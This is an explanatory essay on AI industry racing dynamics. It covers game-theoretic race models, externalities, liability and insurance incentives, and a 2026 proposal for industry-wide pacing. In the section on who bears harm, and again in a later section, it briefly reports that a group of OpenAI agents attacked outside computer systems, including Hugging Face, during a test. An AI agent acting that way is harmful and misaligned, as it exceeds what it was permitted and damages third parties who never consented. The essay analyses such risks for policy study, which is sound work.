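# Does market competition make AI safer? Racing, market incentives and the case for industry self-restraint

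## The question and the main answers to it

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI all aim to be among them, and they compete for customers, staff, investment and the lead. Competition usually serves buyers well, but researchers, critics and the heads of the companies disagree about whether it also makes AI safe enough for everybody else. The dispute became unusually public in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the whole industry slow down.

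Suppose a developer has finished training a model, and its safety staff want two more months to find out whether it could help an amateur attack a power grid and whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A rival is about to release a comparable model. If the developer waits, it will lose some customers to the rival, some of them permanently. If it releases now, nothing bad may happen, since the tests might have found nothing. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

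### Who bears the harm

A developer's incentive to prevent a model's failures depends on whom they hurt. If the model deletes a customer's files, the customer complains, wants a refund and perhaps changes supplier, so the failure hurts the developer too. Protection from harms like this is private safety, and a developer has ordinary commercial reasons to provide it. But if a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, the harm falls on the hospital and its patients, who did not choose the model and cannot take their business elsewhere. Economists call a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction an externality. Public safety is protection from harms that fall mainly on outsiders, and a buyer has little reason to pay for it.

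Bengio and colleagues classify the problem as a market failure. Companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and the cost of developing a product then doesn't reflect all the harm it does to society. Their example is AI-generated sexual imagery made without the subject's consent, where the psychological and social harm falls on the victim.

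*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) works out a similar gap for a firm deciding how widely to deploy a capable AI system that brings a risk of security breaches. If others bear any of the loss from a breach, the firm deploys the system at least as widely as would be best for society, and it may deploy it more widely.

Liability law can shift the line between private and public safety by making developers pay for harm to outsiders. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked outside computer systems during a test. One target was Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that had no part in the test. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Had the damage been large, a court might have made OpenAI pay for it. It is unclear how far the law would do this.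 Bengio and colleagues point out that an injured party may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility.

The word "safety" also needs a narrower definition in this debate. In *AI governance* (2020), an essay on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Allan Dafoe argued that developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to "cut corners". One reader objected that competition often encourages safety, because buyers of cars and baby products pay extra for it and manufacturers advertise it. Dafoe, who has since become director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, replied that competition will indeed reward safety where it helps a firm to win, so nobody needs to worry about that part. "Safety" here should therefore mean only the safety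 that doesn't also improve the product. This excludes making a model follow instructions reliably, which customers value, but includes two months of tests on power-grid attacks, which add very little that a customer would notice.

Dafoe's residual overlaps with public safety, but the two are not the same. Dafoe disagreed with the reader's view that externalities were the whole trouble and that an AI which endangered only its makers and their customers would be no great problem. A competitor can rationally accept more danger to itself to keep up, much as bidders waste money in an auction where the losers must pay their bids too. The strength of the temptation depends on how much a little extra effort improves the chance of winning. Extra effort hardly matters for a company that is far ahead or hopelessly behind, but it can matter a great deal when two companies are nearly level, especially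 in a race, meaning a competition in which coming first earns much more than coming second.

### Two developers and a release date

The release decision can be modelled as a standard game between two developers, A and B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the market for the new models is worth 10. If A and B release at the same time, each gets 5. If one releases two months early, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each model released without the extra tests also creates a risk of an accident that would discredit both companies, which lowers each company's payoff by 2, whichever of them released the model.

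| | B tests for two months | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for two months** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A releases now** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B tests, A gets 6 by releasing and 5 by testing. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by testing. A therefore does better to release whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 1 each, although they could have had 5 each if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both releasing is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. Both testing is not an equilibrium, because either company could raise its payoff from 5 to 6 by releasing instead. When each competitor lowers its safety effort because the others do or may, the process is called a race to the bottom.

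A developer that releases early gains 3 in sales (8 instead of 5, or 5 instead of 2) and loses 2 through the added risk. It ignores the further 2 that its rival loses. If the loss to each company were 4 instead of 2, both would test without an agreement. The dilemma therefore depends on how much a developer gains from speed and how much of the damage it bears itself. The table leaves out harm to outsiders. If every untested model also did 20 in harm to the public, the figures in the table would stay the same, and even two developers who agreed to test would choose the amount of testing that suited the two of them.

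People use the prisoner's dilemma to predict what AI companies will do as well as to explain it. When Amodei proposed a slowdown, the investor Gene Munster cited the dilemma and the rivalry between the United States and China as reasons to expect no real change. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) quoted him comparing the effect to the industry slowing from 200 miles an hour to 195.

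The forecast assumes that the payoffs have this shape. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that they must. The essay's example concerns two countries that could build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, you have a reason to rush too, since getting there first lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and leaves you in charge if all goes well. If the other country is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and being in charge may well not be worth that increase.

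This game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both sides rush and one in which both wait. Game theorists call it a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each side's choice depends heavily on what it expects of the other, so a confident prediction that the rival will rush can bring about the rush. Carlsmith does not claim that AI development is certainly a stag hunt. A player who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever the other does, and would not want an agreement.

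The common complaint that competition leaves society's wellbeing to competitors can mean two different things.

One complaint about competition is that nobody pays firms to protect people who aren't their customers. This is a complaint about externalities, and it would apply equally to a monopolist, since nobody pays a monopolist for public safety either. Anything that makes a firm bear the cost of the harm it causes, such as a court or a regulator, would help.

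Competition can also mean that a firm that holds back leaves the outcome to its rivals. This is a worry about self-restraint, which is a developer's decision to delay, limit or forgo development or release for the sake of safety when the law does not require it. Carlsmith describes two forms of self-restraint. A developer that is ahead can "burn" its lead by spending the time on safety, but only until its rivals catch up. A developer with no lead can drop out of the race, but those who stay in still pose the danger. Even a developer that cared about outsiders as much as about its own profits could decide to release early if it believed that its rival's model was more dangerous.

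### Five answers

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks markets reward safe products. He argues that people will not want agents that are "misaligned with them" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*) and that developers face "significant liability" for harm (ABC News, 2026, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also thinks companies can solve safety problems themselves. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has produced better tools for alignment, the work of making models do what people intend.

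Others hold that competition erodes safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to invest less in safety than they would without it, and less than many of them would like. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already built a mathematical model of this kind of competition. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Grey and Segerie argue that in today's AI industry, when one company cuts its testing to release sooner, the others come under pressure to do the same.

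Anthropic's founders bet that a careful company at the frontier can raise everyone's standards. Amodei calls the result they hope for a "race to the top", in which competitors copy or outdo one another's safety practices because customers, staff or the public reward them for it.

By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that this was not enough and that developers should slow down together. The proposal, called pacing, is to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also spoke in favor of "deliberate pacing".

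Other critics argue that calls for restraint mainly protect incumbents. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would burden newcomers most, and that a common slowdown would let today's leaders cut their spending without fear that a more aggressive rival might overtake them. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reported that the investor Michael Burry called the proposal self-serving. These critics suspect regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves.

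One person can hold more than one of these five positions. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026, suspects regulatory capture and also believes that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably. He does not object to a slowdown as such. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which he tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, since they are the frontier and need nobody's permission. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, fully accepts Amodei's claim that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself, least of all under the guidance of the company that is currently winning.

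## Models of a race to be first

The release-date game has two developers and one yes-or-no choice, so it cannot show what happens when a third developer joins or whether a long lead makes the leader more careful. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that can show both, and later papers on AI races repeatedly refer to it.

### Skill, safety and a score

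In the model, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. If the winner chose s = 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

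In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is what they call enmity. If any team causes a disaster, every team gets 0. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Between companies, enmity measures how much a company loses by coming second, and it need not involve any dislike. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives two reasons why a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster: the advantage of moving first may be modest, or the disaster may threaten a wider economy that the firm cares about.

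Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The size of μ determines how much capability matters compared with recklessness. If μ = 2, a team that abandons all its precautions gains 1 point, which is half the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If μ = 10, that point is only a tenth of the gap. As μ approaches 0, the teams differ only in their precautions, and in the only equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

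Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium. They suggest that teams might reach it in practice by repeatedly trimming their safety a little in response to each other's cuts, until no team gains by cutting further. How much safety the teams give up depends on what they know about each other.

### What the teams know

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the AI research of their day, when groups knew their own staff and budgets but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. Because the n teams are all in the same position, they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

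If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so winning instead of losing is worth es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εes/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is above 1, they choose complete safety.

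Take μ = 2 and e = 1. Cutting safety by 0.1 raises a team's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. With two teams at complete safety, the gain from this cut is about 0.05. The expected loss is also 0.05, because each team wins half the time and the cut adds 0.1 to the disaster risk when it wins. Neither team benefits from cutting, so the disaster risk is zero. With five teams the gain is still 0.05, but the expected loss is only 0.02 because each team wins one race in five. Teams therefore gain by cutting safety until it falls to 0.4, where the disaster risk is 60%. Winning is worth the same in both races, but with five teams each team is less likely to be the one whose safety level matters.

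The calculation changes when each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. A stronger team can be more cautious and still compete, so a natural guess is that each team sets its safety level, s, in proportion to its capability, giving s = kx. The value of k follows in four steps.

1. A team with capability x wins if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. One more unit of capability raises that probability by a fraction (n − 1)/x of itself.
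2. Under the rule, one more unit of capability adds only 1 − k to a team's score, because the team uses k of it for extra safety. A cut of ε in safety therefore helps as much as ε/(1 − k) of extra capability.
3. Winning instead of losing is worth es, which is now ekx. Multiplied together, these terms give a gain of εek(n − 1)/(1 − k) times the probability of winning. The x has cancelled, so the same k suits teams of every strength.
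4. The cost of the cut is ε times the probability of winning. Gain and cost are equal when k = 1/(1 + e(n − 1)).

In a race among n teams, a team of capability x chooses safety s = x/K, where K = 1 + e(n − 1), or complete safety if x is K or more. With μ = 2 and e = 1, K is 2 for two teams and 5 for five. A team of capability 1 therefore chooses a safety of 0.5 against one rival and 0.2 against four. Even the strongest possible team, at capability 2, chooses only 0.4 against four. The most capable team always wins. With two teams, its capability averages 4/3 and its safety 2/3, so the disaster risk is 33%. With five teams, its capability averages 5/3 and its safety 1/3, so the risk is 67%.

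In the remaining case, everyone's capability is public. Only the top two teams matter, along with the gap between their capabilities, Δ. Suppose the leader has capability 1.5 and the runner-up 1.2, with e = 1. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, it would score 1.0. The runner-up could beat that by dropping its safety to just under 0.2, which would give it nearly a 20% chance of a working AI instead of no chance. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.3. It then scores 1.2, and the runner-up can win only by abandoning all precautions, which would gain it nothing.

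In general, overtaking gives the runner-up at most s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore no better for the runner-up as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level of safety, up to a maximum of 1. Dafoe's remark that the temptation is strongest when two companies are nearly level has an exact form here, since at e = 1 the leader's safety equals its lead, Δ.

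| What each team knows | Safety it chooses | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ is en or more |
| Its own capability | x/K | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K) if μ is below K, otherwise Kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e, for the leader | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e, otherwise the same plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

With μ = 2, the formulas give these disaster risks:

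| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity lowers the risk. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. Whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on the model's parameters. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 10, the risk is about 1% if each team knows only its own capability and 10% if everything is public. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and the winner is weak only if every team is. When everything is public, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close. But if skill counts for little and e is below 1,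 public knowledge is safer. At μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk for two teams is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge.

It is not clear that developers should hide their progress. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can get in the way of building the trust rivals need to reach any agreement. In a later model, from *Information Hazards in AI Races*, public knowledge of capabilities improves welfare when the race is less decisive.

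### Two teams or five

Danger rises with the number of teams in every row of the table. When capabilities are public, this is because the leader's average advantage over the runner-up, μ/(n + 1) for n teams, shrinks as teams are added. For μ = 2, it is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most useful way to influence the number of teams is to encourage them to merge.

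As an exception, five teams are slightly safer than two when teams know only their own capability, e = 0.5 and μ = 4, with a disaster risk of about 4.0% against 4.7%. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks, and that the best of many teams is less likely to be weak. But more rivals also make every team less careful, so two teams take risks below a capability of 1.5, and five take them below 3. The winner falls in the risky range more often with five teams (24% of races) than with two (14%). Five teams are still safer overall because a winner in their risky range is usually near the top of it, where teams are almost completely safe. The average risk within the range is therefore one in six, instead of one in three with two teams. This reduction in risk is small compared with the increase when information is public, where going from two teams to five raises the risk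 from 12% to 27%.

These results don't show that a monopoly would be safe. In the model, a team that takes precautions loses only its place in the race, so a team with no rivals would lose nothing and would always choose complete safety. Real precautions take money and time even without a rival. The model also leaves out externalities, which would give even a monopolist a reason to take fewer precautions.

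### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, whereas Armstrong's teams have no resources to allocate. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe, which the economists call doom, but delays arrival.

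They find that when the same total resources are divided among more firms, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Part of the reason, as with Armstrong's teams, is that a firm's own precautions decide the outcome less often when it has more rivals.

Firms in the model race to reach AGI even when its expected payoff to them is negative. The payoff is positive when there are few firms, but above a critical number it turns negative because the danger outweighs the prize. Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026).

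Suppose three evenly matched firms are racing to build AGI. The winner earns 10 if all goes well, a catastrophe costs every firm 20, and the probability of a catastrophe is 40%. Reaching AGI is then worth −2 to the winner, an expected gain of 6 (60% of 10) minus an expected loss of 8 (40% of 20). All three firms would be better off if nobody built it. But if one firm drops out, the others keep racing, so it still faces the expected loss of 8 and gives up its one-in-three chance at the expected gain of 6. Each firm therefore stays in the race, because staying is worth −6 and leaving is worth −8.

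The expected loss of 8 appears on both sides of the firm's comparison, so it cancels out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the same cancellation in a race to AGI. The loss cancels completely only if the race remains exactly as dangerous after a firm leaves. If the firm could bring the probability of catastrophe below 30% by leaving, it would do better to leave. In a crowded field, though, one departure is unlikely to change that probability much.

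Armstrong's model also shows that a team has more reason to want to win if a rival's disaster would ruin it too. If e = 0.5 and every team chooses a safety of 0.6, winning is worth 0.6. Losing is worth half of that, or 0.3, because the loser receives 0.5 only if the winner avoids disaster. A team therefore gains 0.3 by winning instead of losing. If a disaster ruined only the team that caused it, losing would be worth a secure 0.5, and the gain from winning would fall to 0.1.

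Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a single firm can slow the race. Each firm hurries partly because the others do. According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment has to be credible because rivals would have no reason to slow down if the firm could quietly speed up again.

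Limits on computing power, a common proposal for slowing AI down, can backfire in the model. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer. They also make it more dangerous when there are more firms than the critical number, but with fewer firms they can make it safer, because a firm with more resources can do more safety work alongside its development. In that case, a cap on computing power would delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The paper also favors, in some circumstances, a cautious public project that enters the race alongside the private firms.

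This bears on the suspicion that companies ask for regulation only to protect themselves. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita argues that calls for industry-wide rules may be partly self-interested, since a common constraint relieves each firm of the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. A firm could want such a rule for selfish reasons even if it didn't keep newcomers out. But the model also supports consolidation, which established firms would welcome because it leaves them with fewer competitors. Nobody knows the critical number of firms for the real industry, so the model can't be used to determine whether a limit on computing power would help or harm today.

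### How much depends on the prize

In both models, developers compete for one prize at one finishing line. Actual developers earn money along the way, and a customer who buys the first good AI model can switch to a better one a year later. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about rivalry between states, argues that the benefits of winning may be overestimated. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) replace the prize with profits that continue as long as no disaster occurs.

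*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which the importance of coming first can be varied, so its effect can be tested directly. Three labs divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research on more capable models. The race starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so the labs have more of it at each level of capability if the race is slower. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business of some value and one also wins a prize. In the baseline, a lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three labs are tied.

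The baseline race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are inputs to the model, not estimates of the real danger, so the informative results are the changes from that baseline. The risk falls to 49% if finishing early has half as much influence on who wins, and rises to 81% if it has twice as much. It falls to 12% if the labs draw lots for the prize, so that speed gives no advantage, and to 6% if a single rule sets the pace for all three labs in their joint interest.

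Gan explains the differences by asking how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it. Danger is measured as accumulated hazard, where 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, a month must remove only 0.0025, to make up for receiving the rewards a month later. A racing lab requires 0.083, about 33 times as much. Of this, 0.0025 again makes up for the later rewards. Another 0.005 arises because the lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The remaining 0.075 compensates for the risk of losing the prize to a rival.

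The last figure is so large partly because Gan set the strength of the contest so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, which largely fixes the contest's share in advance. The share also depends on the order of the calculation. When Gan removes the contest first, that step accounts for about 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. When Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, the contest accounts for only 39%. The difference can't be divided exactly between the two causes, because chasing the prize and ignoring two thirds of the danger reinforce each other.

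In Gan's model, as in the earlier ones, more competitors mean more risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among competitors, whereas each of Gan's labs brings its own computing power. The risk of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Each new lab is another rival whose prize the others can take, and it reduces the share of the danger that each lab counts as its own. These figures assume that an extra lab adds danger only by changing how fast the others go. If each lab instead brings its own danger, individual labs may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

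Three models thus lead to the same conclusion, for different reasons. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in all of them speed earns a large reward. In Gan's figures, the danger falls a long way when coming first is worth little, even if the number of labs stays the same.

In Gan's model, when one lab commits to a small amount of restraint, its rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with the business that each lab keeps whether or not it wins. With two labs, any prize is large enough, but with three it must be worth more than three times that business, and with four more than eight times. Below those levels, the rivals speed up.

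Gan also finds a way to end the race without a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately and in full, no lab could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. This is consistent with Armstrong's result about information, because Armstrong's teams learn only how strong their rivals are, while Gan's labs acquire the findings that made their rivals strong. Gan says that real publication falls well short of this ideal, since it comes late, labs keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read it too.

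### Precautions that save time

In Armstrong's model, each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. Precautions that improve the product don't contradict this, because Dafoe's narrow definition of safety excludes them. Determining how much safety work remains after that exclusion requires empirical evidence that a model of this kind can't provide.

A stronger objection is that carelessness can cause accidents that slow a team down during the race. Armstrong's model leaves this out, because its disaster comes only after the race is over. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A developer that expects such pauses has a competitive reason to prevent the accidents that cause them. But this incentive applies only to accidents that are small enough to survive and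 obvious enough to force a halt. A flaw that stays hidden until the race is over, which is the kind of failure Armstrong's model describes, does not delay its developer.

Better safety work can also make a race faster, because a developer that feels safer has less reason to wait. In Gan's model the labs normally give 5% of their computing power to safety. If a rule makes all of them give 25%, they raise capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for serving customers. The risk still falls, from 75% to about 54%, but by less than it would have if they had kept their original pace. If safety research instead becomes a quarter more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at the original pace, but the labs speed up and it falls only to 66%.

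### Choosing more than once

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once, simultaneously. Firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also decide only once. Nobody can see what a rival has done and respond to it, so both models leave out threats and conditional promises.

The Anh Han and colleagues dropped this assumption around 2020 with models from evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whatever has been working for others instead of calculating the best choice. Their teams develop AI over many rounds, and in each round they either take precautions or skip them to move faster. Some teams take precautions only as long as their opponent does. If a team can win the race quickly, those that ignore safety come to dominate. When the race is long, the risk of repeated setbacks matters more. Han and colleagues also found conditions in which the danger is low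 enough for society to gain from more risk-taking, so a rule that always required caution would do harm.

A developer can also learn by waiting, a benefit that models with a single decision leave out. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), two players decide in each period whether to build the technology now or wait until they understand it better. They can also build a safer, less capable version that they understand well. If the leader waits, the other player may catch up, so the leader has to weigh what it would learn against the chance of losing its place.

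Repeated choices can change which outcomes are possible. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while watching each other. They find that both racing and pacing are equilibria at intermediate levels of danger.

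## Models in which the market pays for safety

In a race for a single prize, a developer that takes precautions risks falling behind. A firm that hopes to sell to the same customers for years also risks losing them after a failure. Whether this makes the firm careful depends on how much of the damage it bears itself.

Suppose a company can spend $2 million on testing a product before release. A failure would do $100 million of damage, and the tests cut the chance of one from 5% to 1%. Expected damage falls from $5 million to $1 million, so the tests are worth $4 million. A company that bears the whole loss will run them, but one that bears 30% of it saves only $1.2 million and is better off skipping them. The company gains from testing only if a failure would cost it more than $50 million.

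### What a failure costs the company

Lost customers are the part of this cost that depends on competition. Suppose a failure would send business worth $30 million in future profit to rivals. A monopolist might have kept those customers because they had nowhere else to go. The $30 million loss alone is too small to justify the cost of the tests. If a court would also make the company pay its victims $30 million, a failure would cost it $60 million. The tests would then save the company $2.4 million, which is enough for it to run them.

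Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces and liability reinforce each other in this way when a product harms its buyers. The effect is much weaker when the victims are outsiders, such as the patients of a hacked hospital, because the company's customers may have no reason to leave. If they stay, the company faces only the $30 million in damages, and the tests are no longer worth their cost.

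Buyers also have to be able to tell a safe product from an unsafe one. If they can't, the company can't charge more for a tested product, and it loses customers only after something has gone wrong. Even then, customers may not know whom to blame. If customers and courts trace only half of all failures to the company, the average cost of a failure to the company falls from $60 million to $30 million. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes this problem in AI legal services. A client whose case is dismissed may not know whether a software error gives grounds for a claim, and the provider's contract often limits its liability anyway. Buyers can also blame companies that weren't at fault. Trout warns that an AI accident comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the reputation of the whole industry, including its careful companies.

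The law can lower a company's share of the loss as well as raise it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes to reward developers who join a private oversight scheme by protecting them from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when users misuse their models. Whether developers would then take more care depends on whether the scheme demands at least as much as the courts would have.

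A company also can't lose more than it is worth. If the company in the example is worth $40 million, the tests save it at most $1.6 million, and it will skip them even if the law makes it liable for all the harm it causes. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The problem is acute in AI legal services, according to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, because many of the providers are young companies with little money.

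Insurance can solve this problem or make it worse. If the premium is the same with or without tests, an insured company has even less reason to run them, an effect economists call moral hazard. But an insurer that checks for tests could charge about $5 million to cover the $100 million loss if the company doesn't run them, and $1 million if it does. The tests would then save the company $4 million in premiums.

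The $40 million company still wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, because it would pay $3 million with insurance and tests but expects to lose only $2 million without them. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, concludes that the law would have to require insurance, but only for catastrophic risks and ideally from a single specialized insurer owned by the AI developers it covers. Competition among insurers can also be dangerous, and critics of the idea point to insurers that underpriced risks to win market share.

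### Travel agencies and their chatbots

In the example so far, a single company decides whether to test. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a supply chain in which one provider sells access to a language model and several competing firms build it into their services. In one of the paper's examples, travel agencies' chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency would face fines or a damaged reputation for such an error, while the provider would face neither directly. Both the provider and the agencies can make errors rarer by collecting more data for safety training.

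They act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Fewer errors lower an agency's cost per sale, so a safer agency can sell more, partly at its rivals' expense. Suppose two agencies offer moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). Tsoy's formulas imply that a cost saving that raises one agency's profit by $1 million lowers the other's by $250,000, so their joint gain is $750,000. With five agencies, the four rivals lose about $570,000 between them, and the joint gain falls to about $430,000. Because each agency considers only its own gain when it decides how much to invest, the agencies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit.

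More competitors don't necessarily make chatbots safer. Suppose that doubling the safety data halves the cost of errors. With five agencies instead of two, each sells less, so a lower cost per sale is worth less to it, and it uses about 17% less safety data. The amount that would maximize joint profit falls even faster, so five agencies exceed it by 53%, compared with 15% for two. With many agencies, the provider can reverse the decline in safety data, because its work benefits all of them and it may do so much that they add nothing.

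Agencies that invest more than is best for the industry may still invest too little. Tsoy also uses a broader measure that adds what consumers gain from the services. At the same degree of substitution, the agencies invest more than is optimal by this measure only if there are at least eight of them. The measure leaves out the direct harm that errors do to consumers, which Tsoy treats separately.

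The provider may invest too little because it spends the money before it negotiates the fees. Suppose it could spend $3 million on safety data that would save five agencies $1 million each. If bargaining gives it half of the savings, it would recover only $2.5 million, so it doesn't do the work, even though the agencies would have paid $3 million between them. As long as the agencies make up the difference with their own training, the chatbots are just as safe, but at a higher cost. The chatbots become less safe only when the provider would otherwise have done more than the agencies would do for themselves.

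Moving some of the agencies' existing liability to the provider would not change how much either side invests, since the provider would recover the money through higher fees. Adding new liability would raise investment if safety training can prevent most of the costs. Otherwise it could reduce investment by making the whole business less profitable.

This model is hard to apply to frontier developers, mainly because the competition in it is among their customers. Tsoy sketches an extension in which several providers compete, which lowers fees but leaves investment in safety unchanged. It requires some obstacle to switching providers, because price competition would otherwise eliminate their profits and drive them from the market.

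The model also excludes catastrophic risk and covers only less serious errors, which become steadily rarer with more training data. And it assumes that spending on safety never makes an AI system less useful. Tsoy reasons that a firm has already chosen the most profitable balance between safety and usefulness, and extra data only helps it hit that balance more accurately. This fits training a chatbot not to invent cancellation rules, but not a test that delays a release by two months. The model also leaves out any gain to an agency from being first.

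### Releasing now or testing first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, adds a reward for releasing early. It models two firms that each have a new AI system and don't know whether it is safe. A firm can release its system in the first period, after which everybody learns whether it is safe, and withdraw it before the second period if it isn't. Or the firm can test it in the first period and release it in the second if the tests find nothing wrong. An unsafe system does harm D to society, of which the firm pays only a part, L. If one firm releases a safe system early and the other follows later, the early firm keeps more than half of the market.

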